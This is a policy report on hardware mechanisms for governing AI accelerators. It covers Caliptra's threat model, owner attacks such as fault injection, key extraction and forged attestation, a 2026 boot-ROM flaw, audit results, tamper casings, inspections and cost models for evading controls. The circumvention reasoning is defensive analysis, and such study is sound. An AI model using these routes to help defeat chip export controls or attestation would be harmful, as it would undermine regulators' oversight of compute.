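A developer who splits a training run among small clusters does not modify the chips. An owner can also attack the chip itself. Meters, location checks, licences and caps all depend on how well the chip resists such attacks. Caliptra's threat model is public, so outsiders can compare the attacker its designers expected with the one a regulator would face.

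### The attacker in Caliptra's threat model

CHIPS Alliance classifies attackers by their tools, access and expertise. The tools range from ordinary debuggers to the microscopes and ion beams that laboratories use to examine or alter bare silicon. Access is remote or physical, and an attacker with physical access can reach every pin and connector. The levels of expertise are layperson, proficient and expert.

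The threat model covers physical attacks that leave the chip's package closed. An attacker might disturb the power supply or temperature to cause errors, or infer a secret from the chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. It excludes attacks that open the package or strip away layers of the chip. CHIPS Alliance isn't entirely consistent about this, because it also lists an expert who opens the chip to read the fuses as a threat, and suggests shielding the fuses.

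A threat model can include an attack that some chips do not resist. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against induced errors and power measurements, but leaves the physical design to the chip maker. Two accelerators with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand the same attack.

CHIPS Alliance makes much stricter assumptions about software. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker controls all the updatable code on the SoC, including Caliptra's own firmware, and the hardware must still protect those secrets. This threat model suits governance well because an accelerator's owner usually controls the server's software.

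The threat model includes no mitigation for false measurements from the SoC, which an owner who has hijacked the SoC's firmware has a strong incentive to send. CHIPS Alliance also left recovery and updates out of the Caliptra core, partly because a physical attacker can easily defeat them wherever they are implemented. That reasoning is sound, but it means a regulator can't count on a security fix reaching a hostile owner's chips.

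### What ownership adds

A chip's owner has years to attack it, while an intruder in a guarded data centre may have only minutes. The owner also controls the chip's power, cooling, network connection and host software, and can buy spare chips to practise attacks on, even if the attacks destroy them.

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), the report of NCC Group's audit, points out that someone who holds a device for a long time can keep trying to induce an error until an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a million succeeds, then at one try per second an intruder with an hour will almost certainly fail, but an owner will succeed in about 12 days on average. Software defences, such as random delays, lower the success rate without removing the problem. The report therefore recommends sensors and other hardware protections.

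Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to resist a secret $1 billion project with hardware expertise but no state backing. He also considers a harder case, in which a state openly attacks its own chips. That state may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Commercial security features were not built for either opponent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says their designers don't usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari cites a similar RAND finding that the H100's protections keep cloud customers apart but don't defend the GPU's own operation against physical attack. Smartphone makers have tried harder. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that some phones have secure processors meant to resist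 induced errors and leaks through power use, but that researchers have attacked those too. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access could expose attestation keys on some confidential-computing servers.

### One stolen key

Each Caliptra chip has its own secret, so a thief who extracts one chip's key can impersonate only that chip. The harm depends on what the key is for.

For location checks, the harm grows with the number of keys. If a registry lists 5,000 accelerators in Malaysia and the owner has moved them all to China, he needs 5,000 keys to answer the checks from Malaysia. Similarly, to falsify the metering totals of 4,000 chips in a training run, he needs 4,000 keys, unless he can make the chips themselves sign false totals.

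If a server releases model weights to any machine with a valid attestation report, a thief needs only one key to steal them. He uses the key to forge a report, receives the weights, and can then copy them to as many machines as he likes.

Licences and speed caps depend much less on the chip's private key. The chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key, so extracting the chip's private key doesn't help the owner forge a licence. But it does help if the regulator relies on reports signed with that key, for instance to confirm that earlier licences have expired.

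Recovering from a stolen secret is difficult because the manufacturer can't replace a chip's permanent identity. A new local identity helps if someone stole the secret before delivery, but not if the owner stole it, because the new identity depends on random bits that the owner burns into the fuses.

### A flaw in every chip

An attacker who finds a flaw in a chip's design can use it on every chip of that design. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, disclosed a flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM and rated its severity medium, at 5.7 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, an attacker could get past secure boot during an update in subsystem mode, so that Caliptra ran altered firmware while its attestation reports still showed the hash of the approved version. The attacker would first need control of the manufacturer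 control unit's firmware, which makes the flaw much harder to use.

The medium rating is reasonable for a cloud company. The flaw is more serious for a regulator, because the false report looks exactly like a true one. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* lists ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 as affected. Few accelerators, if any, are likely to contain version 2.1, because it is so recent. But a ROM is part of the silicon, so a corrected version protects only chips made afterwards.

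A shared design spreads such a flaw across companies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the security design between chips, so that an attacker who defeats one can't defeat them all. Caliptra's founders instead wanted every vendor to adopt a common block unchanged. The advantage is that more people examine that block than would examine any one vendor's private design.

Manufacturing creates a similar risk. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging the most serious threat from a state, because it would reach a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommends combining several. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. Theft of the manufacturer's certificate-signing key from the factory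 could be as bad as a backdoor, because the thief could create identities for any number of chips that don't exist.

### What the 2023 audit found

Microsoft commissioned NCC Group's audit, which took place in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on Caliptra's ROM, its first updatable code and its runtime firmware, with two colleagues in support. They reported 26 findings.

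| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

One of the high-severity findings was in the ROM's firmware check. A malicious SoC could have had Caliptra verify a clean image and then run a malicious one. The flaw disclosed in 2026 differed in detail but also allowed code to run that Caliptra had not checked. The other high-severity finding was in attestation, where changing one set of measurements could affect another set's keys, so a signature might not match its certificate.

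Kisliakov and colleagues confirmed in October that the Caliptra team had fixed the vulnerabilities, but listed one informational finding as an accepted risk. They praised the team's choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one minor error of that kind.

This was a good result for young code, but the audit had limits:

- The circuit design was not formally in scope, though the consultants briefly examined the part that checks elliptic-curve signatures.
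- The firmware had hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual checks don't apply, and the consultants had no time to review them all.
- They had to use an outdated specification for one of the main attestation functions, because the new draft was private.
- They reviewed code and did not attack a finished chip.

They also found that Caliptra's defence against induced errors covered only parts of the ROM and none of the later firmware. The Caliptra team strengthened the defence in response.

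The audit came before version 1.0, so it didn't cover subsystem mode. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists later audits that covered the circuit design as well as the ROM and firmware. Microsoft says outside firms have also formally verified parts of Caliptra, which means proving mathematically that a design has certain properties. These are improvements, but a flaw still got into the 2.1 ROM. A determined owner can also put in far more work than an auditor. Ten engineers working for a year put in about 2,500 person-days, more than 80 times what NCC Group spent.

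### An owner who stops answering

The owner's easiest option is to unplug the network cable. This doesn't require defeating any cryptography, and tamper protection can't prevent it.

| Function | One chip's key is stolen | Every chip has the same serious flaw | The owner stops answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Anyone with the key can forge that chip's reports | Reports from the whole model are doubtful | No reports |
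| Firmware authorisation | Still works | Unapproved firmware may run anywhere | Still works, but the owner can keep old firmware |
| Usage metering | False totals for one chip | All totals are doubtful | No totals |
| Location verification | Another device can answer for the chip | Any chip's location may be false | Location unknown |
| Offline licensing | Mostly still works | Chips may run without a licence | Chips halt when their licences run out |
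| Enforced limits | Caps still work, but an impostor may pass as an approved partner | Caps may fail everywhere | Caps still work |

An owner who refuses to send reports can defeat the chip's reporting functions, but the refusal has little effect on functions that act inside the chip. CNAS therefore recommends an operating licence for owners who refuse a legally required check. Such a licence needs the protected meter and the control point that Caliptra lacks. A serious flaw in the licence check would remove the restriction from every chip at once.

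Without a licence, someone has to check the chips in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical mechanisms that aren't ready, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But a state that has stopped answering attestation challenges may also refuse to let inspectors in.

### Casings that react to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-resistant chip makes an attack too expensive for some opponents but not all. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack happened, but doesn't prevent it. A tamper-respondent chip acts when it detects an attack, for example by erasing its keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for a chip that no relevant opponent can afford to defeat, and nobody has demonstrated an AI accelerator that meets that standard.

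FlexHEG's casing would be tamper-respondent. Some security modules already erase their keys when someone opens them, so the principle is well established. However, most of the research is on smart cards and other small devices, which produce far less heat than an accelerator.

The sensors also need power, so unless the casing has a battery, an owner could open it undetected after switching the chip off or intercepting it in transit. Alternatively, the chip can derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the casing. Opening the casing changes those variations, so the chip can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off at the time.

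False alarms would be expensive. Suppose each casing wrongly detects an attack once every ten years. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would then have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. The operator might tolerate that if each alarm only paused the chip, but if each alarm destroyed it, the operator would lose a tenth of the cluster every year. Technicians also couldn't open the casings for repairs.

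A casing protects individual chips against physical attacks, but not against bugs that the owner can exploit through a chip's ordinary connections.

### Inspections and revoked certificates

Inspections work well with tamper-evident chips because an owner who needs many altered chips is easy to catch. If he has altered a fraction *f* of his chips and an inspector examines *n* at random, the chance of missing them all is about

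(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner has altered 1,000 of his 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 30 has a 4% chance of missing them all. If he has altered 100, the inspector must examine about 300 for about the same chance of detection. These figures hold only if the owner shows the inspector all his chips and tampering leaves visible marks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that as chips grow more complex, they become harder to alter, but alterations also become harder to find.

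Evidence of tampering deters only owners who fear discovery. Ansari compares the approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to detect violations and can't physically prevent them. Detection is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members want to stay in it, but it won't deter a state that has decided to leave.

After a key theft, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate so that verifiers stop accepting it. CHIPS Alliance recommends that manufacturers run an online service for checking the certificates of permanent identities. Caliptra has no such service for local identities, so verifiers must keep their own list of approved ones or reject a certificate higher in the chain, which may affect other chips.

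Revocation works only if somebody discovers the theft. Responses under one identity from two countries on the same day would be a strong clue, but a careful owner would keep the real chip offline. Revocation also doesn't stop the chip from running. It does leave the chip with no confirmed location instead of a false one, which at least gives an inspector a reason to look for it.

If a flaw affects every chip of a given model, revoking all their certificates would harm honest owners. If 500 of 100,000 chips were in hostile hands, for example, revocation would also cut off the other 99,500. Honest owners can install a fix and get new keys if the flaw is in updatable firmware, but they may have no such remedy if it is in the ROM.

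### Is it enough to make each chip expensive to attack?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so a defence doesn't have to protect every chip perfectly. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Ansari says circumvention should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and should leave evidence when a state attempts it.

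Whether this works depends on how the attack's cost grows with the number of chips. If *n* is the number of chips an attacker needs, the cost of each working chip is

*F* ÷ *n* + (*P* + *V*) ÷ *s*

Here *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *P* is the price of a chip, *V* is the cost of attacking each chip, and *s* is the share of chips that survive. In an invented example, development costs $100 million and a chip costs $30,000. A physical attack takes $20,000 of work per chip and ruins half of them. An attack through a shared flaw takes almost no work per chip and ruins none.

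| Attack | Cost per chip for 10,000 chips | Cost per chip for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work on each chip | $110,000 | $101,000 |
| A flaw that every chip shares | $40,000 | $31,000 |

In the physical attack, the attacker pays more than three times the normal price per chip, and buying more chips barely lowers it. A company that could legally buy or rent accelerators would do that instead. With a shared flaw, the extra cost per chip almost disappears at scale. Making each chip more expensive to attack physically therefore does little good unless the chip's logic is also sound, so a bug in a common ROM worries a regulator more than a laboratory that can open one chip a day does.

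Petrie's off-switch would make the physical attack harder, because the attacker would have to defeat most of a chip's security blocks. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against induced errors and leaked secrets. But the main version of the block has no secret to leak, and even if the remaining protections doubled the block's size, 10,000 blocks would use about 1% of an H100's transistors.

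The argument is weakest when the attacker is a state. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable attacker to alter thousands of chips one by one, but gives no cost estimate. In the example, 10,000 unlocked chips cost $1.1 billion. A large state with no other source of comparable chips could afford that, and would compare the price with the cost of making its own chips rather than with what an American company pays Nvidia.

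CNAS would deal with this uncertainty by introducing the mechanisms in stages. An early operating licence, delivered as a firmware update, would be an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would follow for sites that inspectors can occasionally visit, and later generations would depend less on inspections. The US government would also offer a prize for finding weaknesses in existing chips, and would license exports to different regions according to each chip's security features.

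## Can the block be extended without redesigning accelerators?

CNAS can propose an early operating licence because it believes chip makers have already done much of the engineering. In its 2024 report, CNAS describes much of the functionality that governance requires as "already widely deployed on various chips", including cutting-edge AI chips. If so, vendors could extend their existing security hardware without changing the rest of the accelerator.

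### The case for extension

CNAS takes its examples from ordinary products. Apple uses security hardware on the iPhone to block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games use a PC's TPM to stop cheating. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features.

CNAS then sketches a chip that combines these features. Every high-performance datacentre AI chip would have a hardened security module, which would check that the firmware and software were valid and up to date. Where a rule required a licence, the module would also check the licence. If any check failed, the module would block the chip, so owners would have to install security fixes. CNAS says that current AI chips have some of these components and that companies could probably supply the rest with "moderate development effort". It sees protection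 against tampering as the main difficulty.

CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) adds that export controls on AI chips are hard to target well, which helps explain the interest in more selective tools.

Google's checks protect Google, so they don't have to withstand a hostile owner. The iPhone is a better precedent because Apple enforces a rule that some owners dislike. However, owners have repeatedly found ways around it.

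### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's April 2026 review is less encouraging. Ansari collected proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped into 20 mechanisms, and graded each by the most advanced version that anyone had publicly documented. The grades follow technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that engineers use:

- *Currently deployable* (levels 7–9) means that a working prototype or product exists.
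- *Near-term* (4–6) means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D* (2–3) means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative* (1) means that nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

Many mechanisms have an easier and a harder version, with a grade for each.

| Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable |
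| Classifying workloads | Deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Tracking chips' location | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Chip registries and trade data | Deployable for trade data; near-term for registries |
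| Attesting a workload from a protected area of the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with licences | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
| Physical inspections | Deployable |
| Suspending cloud accounts | Deployable |
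| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Export controls | Deployable |
| Compute licensing | Deployable for reporting; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
| Controls on the chipmaking supply chain | Deployable for monitoring and equipment; near-term for fuller production controls |

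Nine mechanisms have a deployable version, and none of those versions requires changing the chip. Of the chip's own functions, only software location tracking and attestation with existing commercial features reach the near-term grade.

These grades are one author's judgement of published work, without an expert panel or independent review. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower grade, which makes the results more pessimistic. The review also leaves out how much chip area and power each mechanism needs and how much it adds to manufacturing costs.

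CNAS and Ansari disagree less than their main conclusions suggest, because CNAS mostly counts individual components while Ansari rates complete mechanisms. A chip can contain a secure key, a performance counter and a circuit that lowers the clock speed, all in commercial use, even if no one has connected them into a meter or a licence.

### Five premises

The argument that vendors can simply extend the block depends on five premises:

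1. The chip already has a trusted anchor.
2. The anchor's firmware can take new rules.
3. The anchor can observe whatever the rule governs.
4. It can reach a control point that stops or slows the work.
5. All of this holds against the chip's owner.

All the premises have to be true of the same function. A chip that counts clock cycles reliably and refuses unapproved firmware satisfies the third premise for counting and the fourth for firmware control, but it still can't stop when an allowance runs out.

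#### Is there a trusted anchor?

Leading accelerators do have a root of trust. According to Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100, quoted by Petrie (2024) in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, a device called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot from it. The CEC also blocks old firmware and revoked keys.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a similar check on Nvidia GPUs up to the Ampere generation. After a reset, a program called FWSEC verifies firmware before loading it onto the GPU's smaller processors. The kernel's developers worked this out from public drivers and documents and warn that the details may change.

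Outsiders therefore know that Nvidia's anchor exists but know little about how well it works. A government could answer the objection for future chips by requiring Nvidia to open the design to inspectors or to use Caliptra, whose design is already public.

#### Can its firmware take new rules?

Caliptra's own code is a poor place to add governance functions, because CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt it unchanged and leaves advanced uses to a separate roadmap. A vendor that added a licence checker on its own would no longer be running the code that others had examined.

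The rules could go into the manufacturer control unit (MCU) instead, since each vendor customises the MCU's firmware. A vendor could write a licence checker for it, and Caliptra would verify the checker like any other firmware. Designers may also surround the subsystem with their own mailboxes, firewalls and sensors.

This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the benefit of a shared design. If five vendors each wrote a licence checker, a regulator would have to audit five programs, and re-audit each one with every release.

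CHIPS Alliance can also change Caliptra itself, as it did for OCP L.O.C.K. Major decisions need approval from three-quarters of the four founding companies, so any three could add a governance function even if the fourth objected.

Nvidia would probably object. In *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, it argues that no secret backdoor can be a good one, and that layered security should keep any single vulnerability from shutting down a system. It cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The point about secrecy doesn't apply to a licensing scheme with a published design, and CNAS also rejects secret monitoring and backdoors. The point about shutdowns is stronger, because an attacker who breaks a licence checker could stop the whole chip. No new rule can run on Nvidia's chips without its signature, so the block can technically be extended without redesigning the accelerators, but only with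 Nvidia's consent or a law requiring it.

#### Can it observe what the rule governs?

That depends on the rule. Caliptra already records the firmware's identity, and MCU firmware could read a timer to count clock cycles. A count of arithmetic operations has to come from counters in the compute cores, which the host can reset on an H100.

CNAS suggests using a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine. A developer could use it to prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used, without revealing the data. Ansari considers these environments suitable for limited tasks on one GPU, but not yet for attesting a frontier training run on thousands. Nvidia says it will extend them to groups of GPUs. That would help, but a verifier would still have to check whether the developer had left some groups out.

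#### Can it reach a control point?

Nvidia could probably extend the block on its GPUs without redesigning them. FWSEC loads firmware onto the PMU, the processor that manages power, and onto the GSP, which manages the GPU as a whole. Nvidia writes and signs that firmware, so the company could presumably use it to slow the chip.

Ansari quotes Sastry and colleagues as calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". That is fair for a governance system that must resist states, but Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining had already shown that a vendor can slow its own chips when they do a particular kind of work.

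Caliptra offers less assurance because the connection between a GO bit and the compute cores is outside the subsystem, and each designer decides how to make it. Petrie recommends attaching the usage check to an operation that the chip must perform often and that an owner can't easily disable, so that the check can stop a run in progress.

#### Does it hold against the owner?

CNAS concedes that companies must harden existing technology before anyone relies on it against an adversary. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the defences a chip needs depend on the setting.

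The history of similar products isn't reassuring. Intel had strong commercial reasons to make SGX, which isolates programs on ordinary processors, secure, but Ansari lists a series of attacks on it, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. For firmware licences, Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attacker could target single points of failure.

Defenders of extension can reply, as Ansari does, that cheating only has to cost more than complying. This is convincing for a cloud company that needs a vendor's support and next generation of chips, but much weaker for a smuggler. For a state attacking its own chips, there is no good reason to believe that cheating would cost more than complying on any accelerator now on sale.

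### How deep the change has to go

"Without redesigning accelerators" can mean several things. A vendor or regulator could make changes at five levels:

1. The verifier only. The chip stays the same, and a remote server asks new questions or acts differently on the answers.
2. Software or firmware on chips in the field.
3. New wiring in the next chip, including small circuits such as counters, around compute cores that don't change.
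4. An added part beside the chip, such as a network card or a guarding processor.
5. New circuits inside the compute cores, memory controllers or link controllers.

Only the fifth level requires a full redesign of the accelerator. The levels are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, though an added part, unlike new wiring, can be fitted to chips already sold.

The table gives the lowest level that would achieve each function. One column assumes approved firmware behaves as its vendor intended. The other assumes the owner has taken control of the SoC's firmware after start-up, but not of Caliptra's firmware. Nobody has built most of these functions, so the placements are judgements about the published designs.

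| Function | If the firmware behaves | If the owner controls the firmware | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting which firmware started | Verifier | New wiring | Caliptra has to hash the code itself, because a hijacked SoC can send a false hash. |
| Refusing unapproved firmware | Firmware, on chips with secure boot | New wiring | A GO wire can hold back a processor that software would otherwise release. |
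| Verifying location | Firmware | Firmware | Hijacked firmware can request signatures but can't copy a key that the hardware hides. |
| Counting hours in use | Firmware | New wiring | The cycle counter and its stored total must be out of the firmware's reach. |
| Counting operations | Firmware | Inside the cores | Firmware can reset the counters that exist now. |
| Checking a licence at start-up | Firmware | New wiring | Hijacked firmware can skip a check, but it can't skip a gate in hardware. |
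| Stopping when a licence runs out | Firmware | New wiring | The countdown has to reach the clock without passing through firmware. |
| Capping speed | Firmware | New wiring | Chips can already lower their clock speed, but something must lock the setting. |
| Capping traffic that leaves a rack | Added part | Added part | The traffic passes through network cards and switches, whatever firmware the chip runs. |
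| Capping direct links according to the partner | Inside the link controllers | Inside the link controllers | The traffic never reaches an outside device, and each packet needs a check. |
| Restricting the type of workload | Firmware, for a narrow rule | Added part, or circuits on the data path | A broad rule needs a guard that examines the work as it runs. |

For most functions, then, resisting hijacked firmware means waiting for a new chip, but not for new compute cores. The exceptions are counts of operations, link caps that depend on the partner, and broad rules about workloads. These are the functions closest to what an agreement on AI training would need.

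Location verification does unusually well because it needs nothing from the accelerator except a signature, and physics supplies the measurement.

Neither column covers an owner who opens the chip's package. With a single countdown circuit, that owner has only one part to attack. Petrie would instead spread thousands of licence checkers among the compute circuits, which is a change at the fifth level.

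### A GO bit and a lapsed licence

Caliptra 2.x already has a signal that gives firmware permission to run, but a regulator may not be able to stop an accelerator by having Caliptra withdraw that permission. Suppose an accelerator has Caliptra in subsystem mode and a week-long licence that lapses at noon on Monday, in the middle of a training run.

Caliptra doesn't detect when the allowance runs out, because it has no trusted clock and stays idle until it receives a command. The MCU's firmware has to track the allowance with a counter that the owner can't reset, and respond when the allowance reaches zero.

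The MCU then needs Caliptra to clear a GO bit. During an update, Caliptra clears it once the replacement firmware has passed its checks, but a lapsed licence comes with no replacement. The vendor could ask CHIPS Alliance for a command that clears the bit without one. Or it could keep the update procedure and list in the signed manifest a second version of the firmware, which starts normally but refuses customers' work. The MCU would activate this version at noon, and Caliptra would not have to change.

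The effect also depends on which bit Caliptra clears. If it clears the MCU's own bit, the wire goes low and the MCU stops, but the compute cores keep running, as they would during an update. This is worse than leaving the bit set, because the MCU is also the processor that would receive a renewed licence.

A better choice is the bit for the scheduler, the processor that assigns work to the compute cores. The effect of clearing that bit depends on what the designer connected to the wire.

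| Where the scheduler's GO wire leads | What happens to the training run |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the MCU's firmware released the scheduler at start-up | It continues. |
| A circuit that releases the scheduler once and then ignores the wire | It continues. |
| A circuit that halts the scheduler whenever the wire is low | No new work starts, but work already on the cores continues. |
| A circuit that also stops the cores' clock | It stops almost at once. |

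Halting only the scheduler might leave the cores busy for weeks. Most pieces of work finish in a fraction of a second, but a programmer can write one that stays on the cores and fetches more work from memory without the scheduler.

For work to stop at noon, the accelerator must therefore already have:

- a protected cycle counter and a record of used licences
- MCU firmware that checks licences and responds when the allowance runs out
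- a way to clear the scheduler's bit while the MCU stays on
- a wire that stops the cores' clock whenever it is low, and not only at start-up
- a way to deliver a new licence while the cores are stopped.

None of this changes the compute cores, but the manufacturer has to build the counter, the protected record and the wire into the chip.

If the owner hijacks the MCU's firmware on Sunday, the MCU never sends Caliptra the request to clear the bit, and the run continues. The designer could fix this with a small countdown circuit that stops the clock by itself at zero. The circuit would have to accept new allowances only from Caliptra or from its own signature checker, or the hijacked MCU could keep refilling it. With this circuit added, the GO bit would matter only at start-up, and the vendor would have built something close to one of Petrie's off-switches.

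Lawful owners would want a warning before a licence expires. In many training runs the chips wait for one another at every step, so one accelerator with a lapsed licence could stall 10,000. The MCU's firmware could warn the operator an hour ahead, leaving time to install a new licence or save the model.

### How long it would take

The published estimates cover firmware, devices beside the chip, and new chips.

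| Work | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for a firmware licence | 3 months | Petrie |
| More robust version of the same | 6 months | Petrie |
| Deployment to new and existing chips | Within 12 months, at best | Petrie |
| Designing and testing one version of FlexHEG for existing chips | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Hardened security on new chips | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
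| Getting enough of the new chips into use | A further 4 years | Ansari, citing the CNAS report |

Not all of these estimates are independent. Petrie's estimate of two to four years for hardware licensing and Ansari's timetable for metering both come from the CNAS report, so if CNAS was too optimistic, both of those estimates are too.

The shortest CNAS estimate, 18 months from January 2024, ran out in mid-2025. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attacks. This doesn't refute CNAS, which assumed serious work by leading companies, but 18 months is still a guess because no company has publicly begun the project.

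Scher and Thiergart's figure for a device beside the chip covers design and testing, but someone then has to make and install the devices. If design and testing take one to two years, and production and installation take about another year, a project that began in January 2027 would finish between early 2029 and early 2030. A new chip that took the same time to design would still have to replace existing chips.

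Ansari also estimates how long governments will be able to demand changes to chips. They can do so now because a few companies in a few countries make all the advanced ones. On Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, that advantage fades by about 2032, as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. On the optimistic ones, it lasts until about 2036. CNAS's development time plus the four years of deployment comes to 5.5 to 8 years, so if work began in April 2026, governed chips would be common enough between late 2031 and spring 2034. Only the fastest schedule would finish before the pessimistic date, and by just a few months. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for a late start.

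Money and demand will affect the schedule as much as engineering. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department promise companies future access to export markets if they build particular security features. This would cost no public money and would give Nvidia a reason to do work it otherwise opposes. Ansari recommends that governments pay for the research and warns them against passing laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

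CNAS adds that governments needn't use the features as soon as chips contain them. That is a reasonable argument for putting a protected counter and a clock-stopping wire into the next generation of accelerators, since both are small and nobody can add them later. Foreign buyers may disagree, because the chips would contain an off-switch even if no government used it.

### Chips already in use

Accelerators already in data centres can gain any function that a verifier, a firmware release or an added part can provide. Those with a suitable root of trust can prove their identity and answer location checks. With new firmware, some could also count clock cycles and stop running if they have no licence. Scher and Thiergart mention that a second processor beside an existing chip could report the chip's location, so location checks might cover even chips with a poor root of trust.

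A firmware licence works only if the owner can't return to the previous version. Petrie proposes that owners raise the minimum firmware version in the chip's fuses when they install the update, then prove through attestation that they did so. If a chip's attestation reports don't include the minimum version, the vendor would have to add it. If an owner refuses the update, the chip keeps working as before.

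No update can give these chips a GO wire, a counter that firmware can't reset, better protection for their keys or a corrected ROM. An added part makes up for some of this, but installing it requires access to the chip. If each installation took an hour, 50 technicians working 2,000 hours a year could fit parts to 100,000 accelerators a year. Finding the accelerators would be harder, because the ones that most worry an export office are undeclared.

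Older chips will matter less as companies build new ones. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would provide half of it after one year and about 6% after four, even if none of them wore out. But a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a fixed amount of work, and 10,000 H100s could still do it in 289 days.
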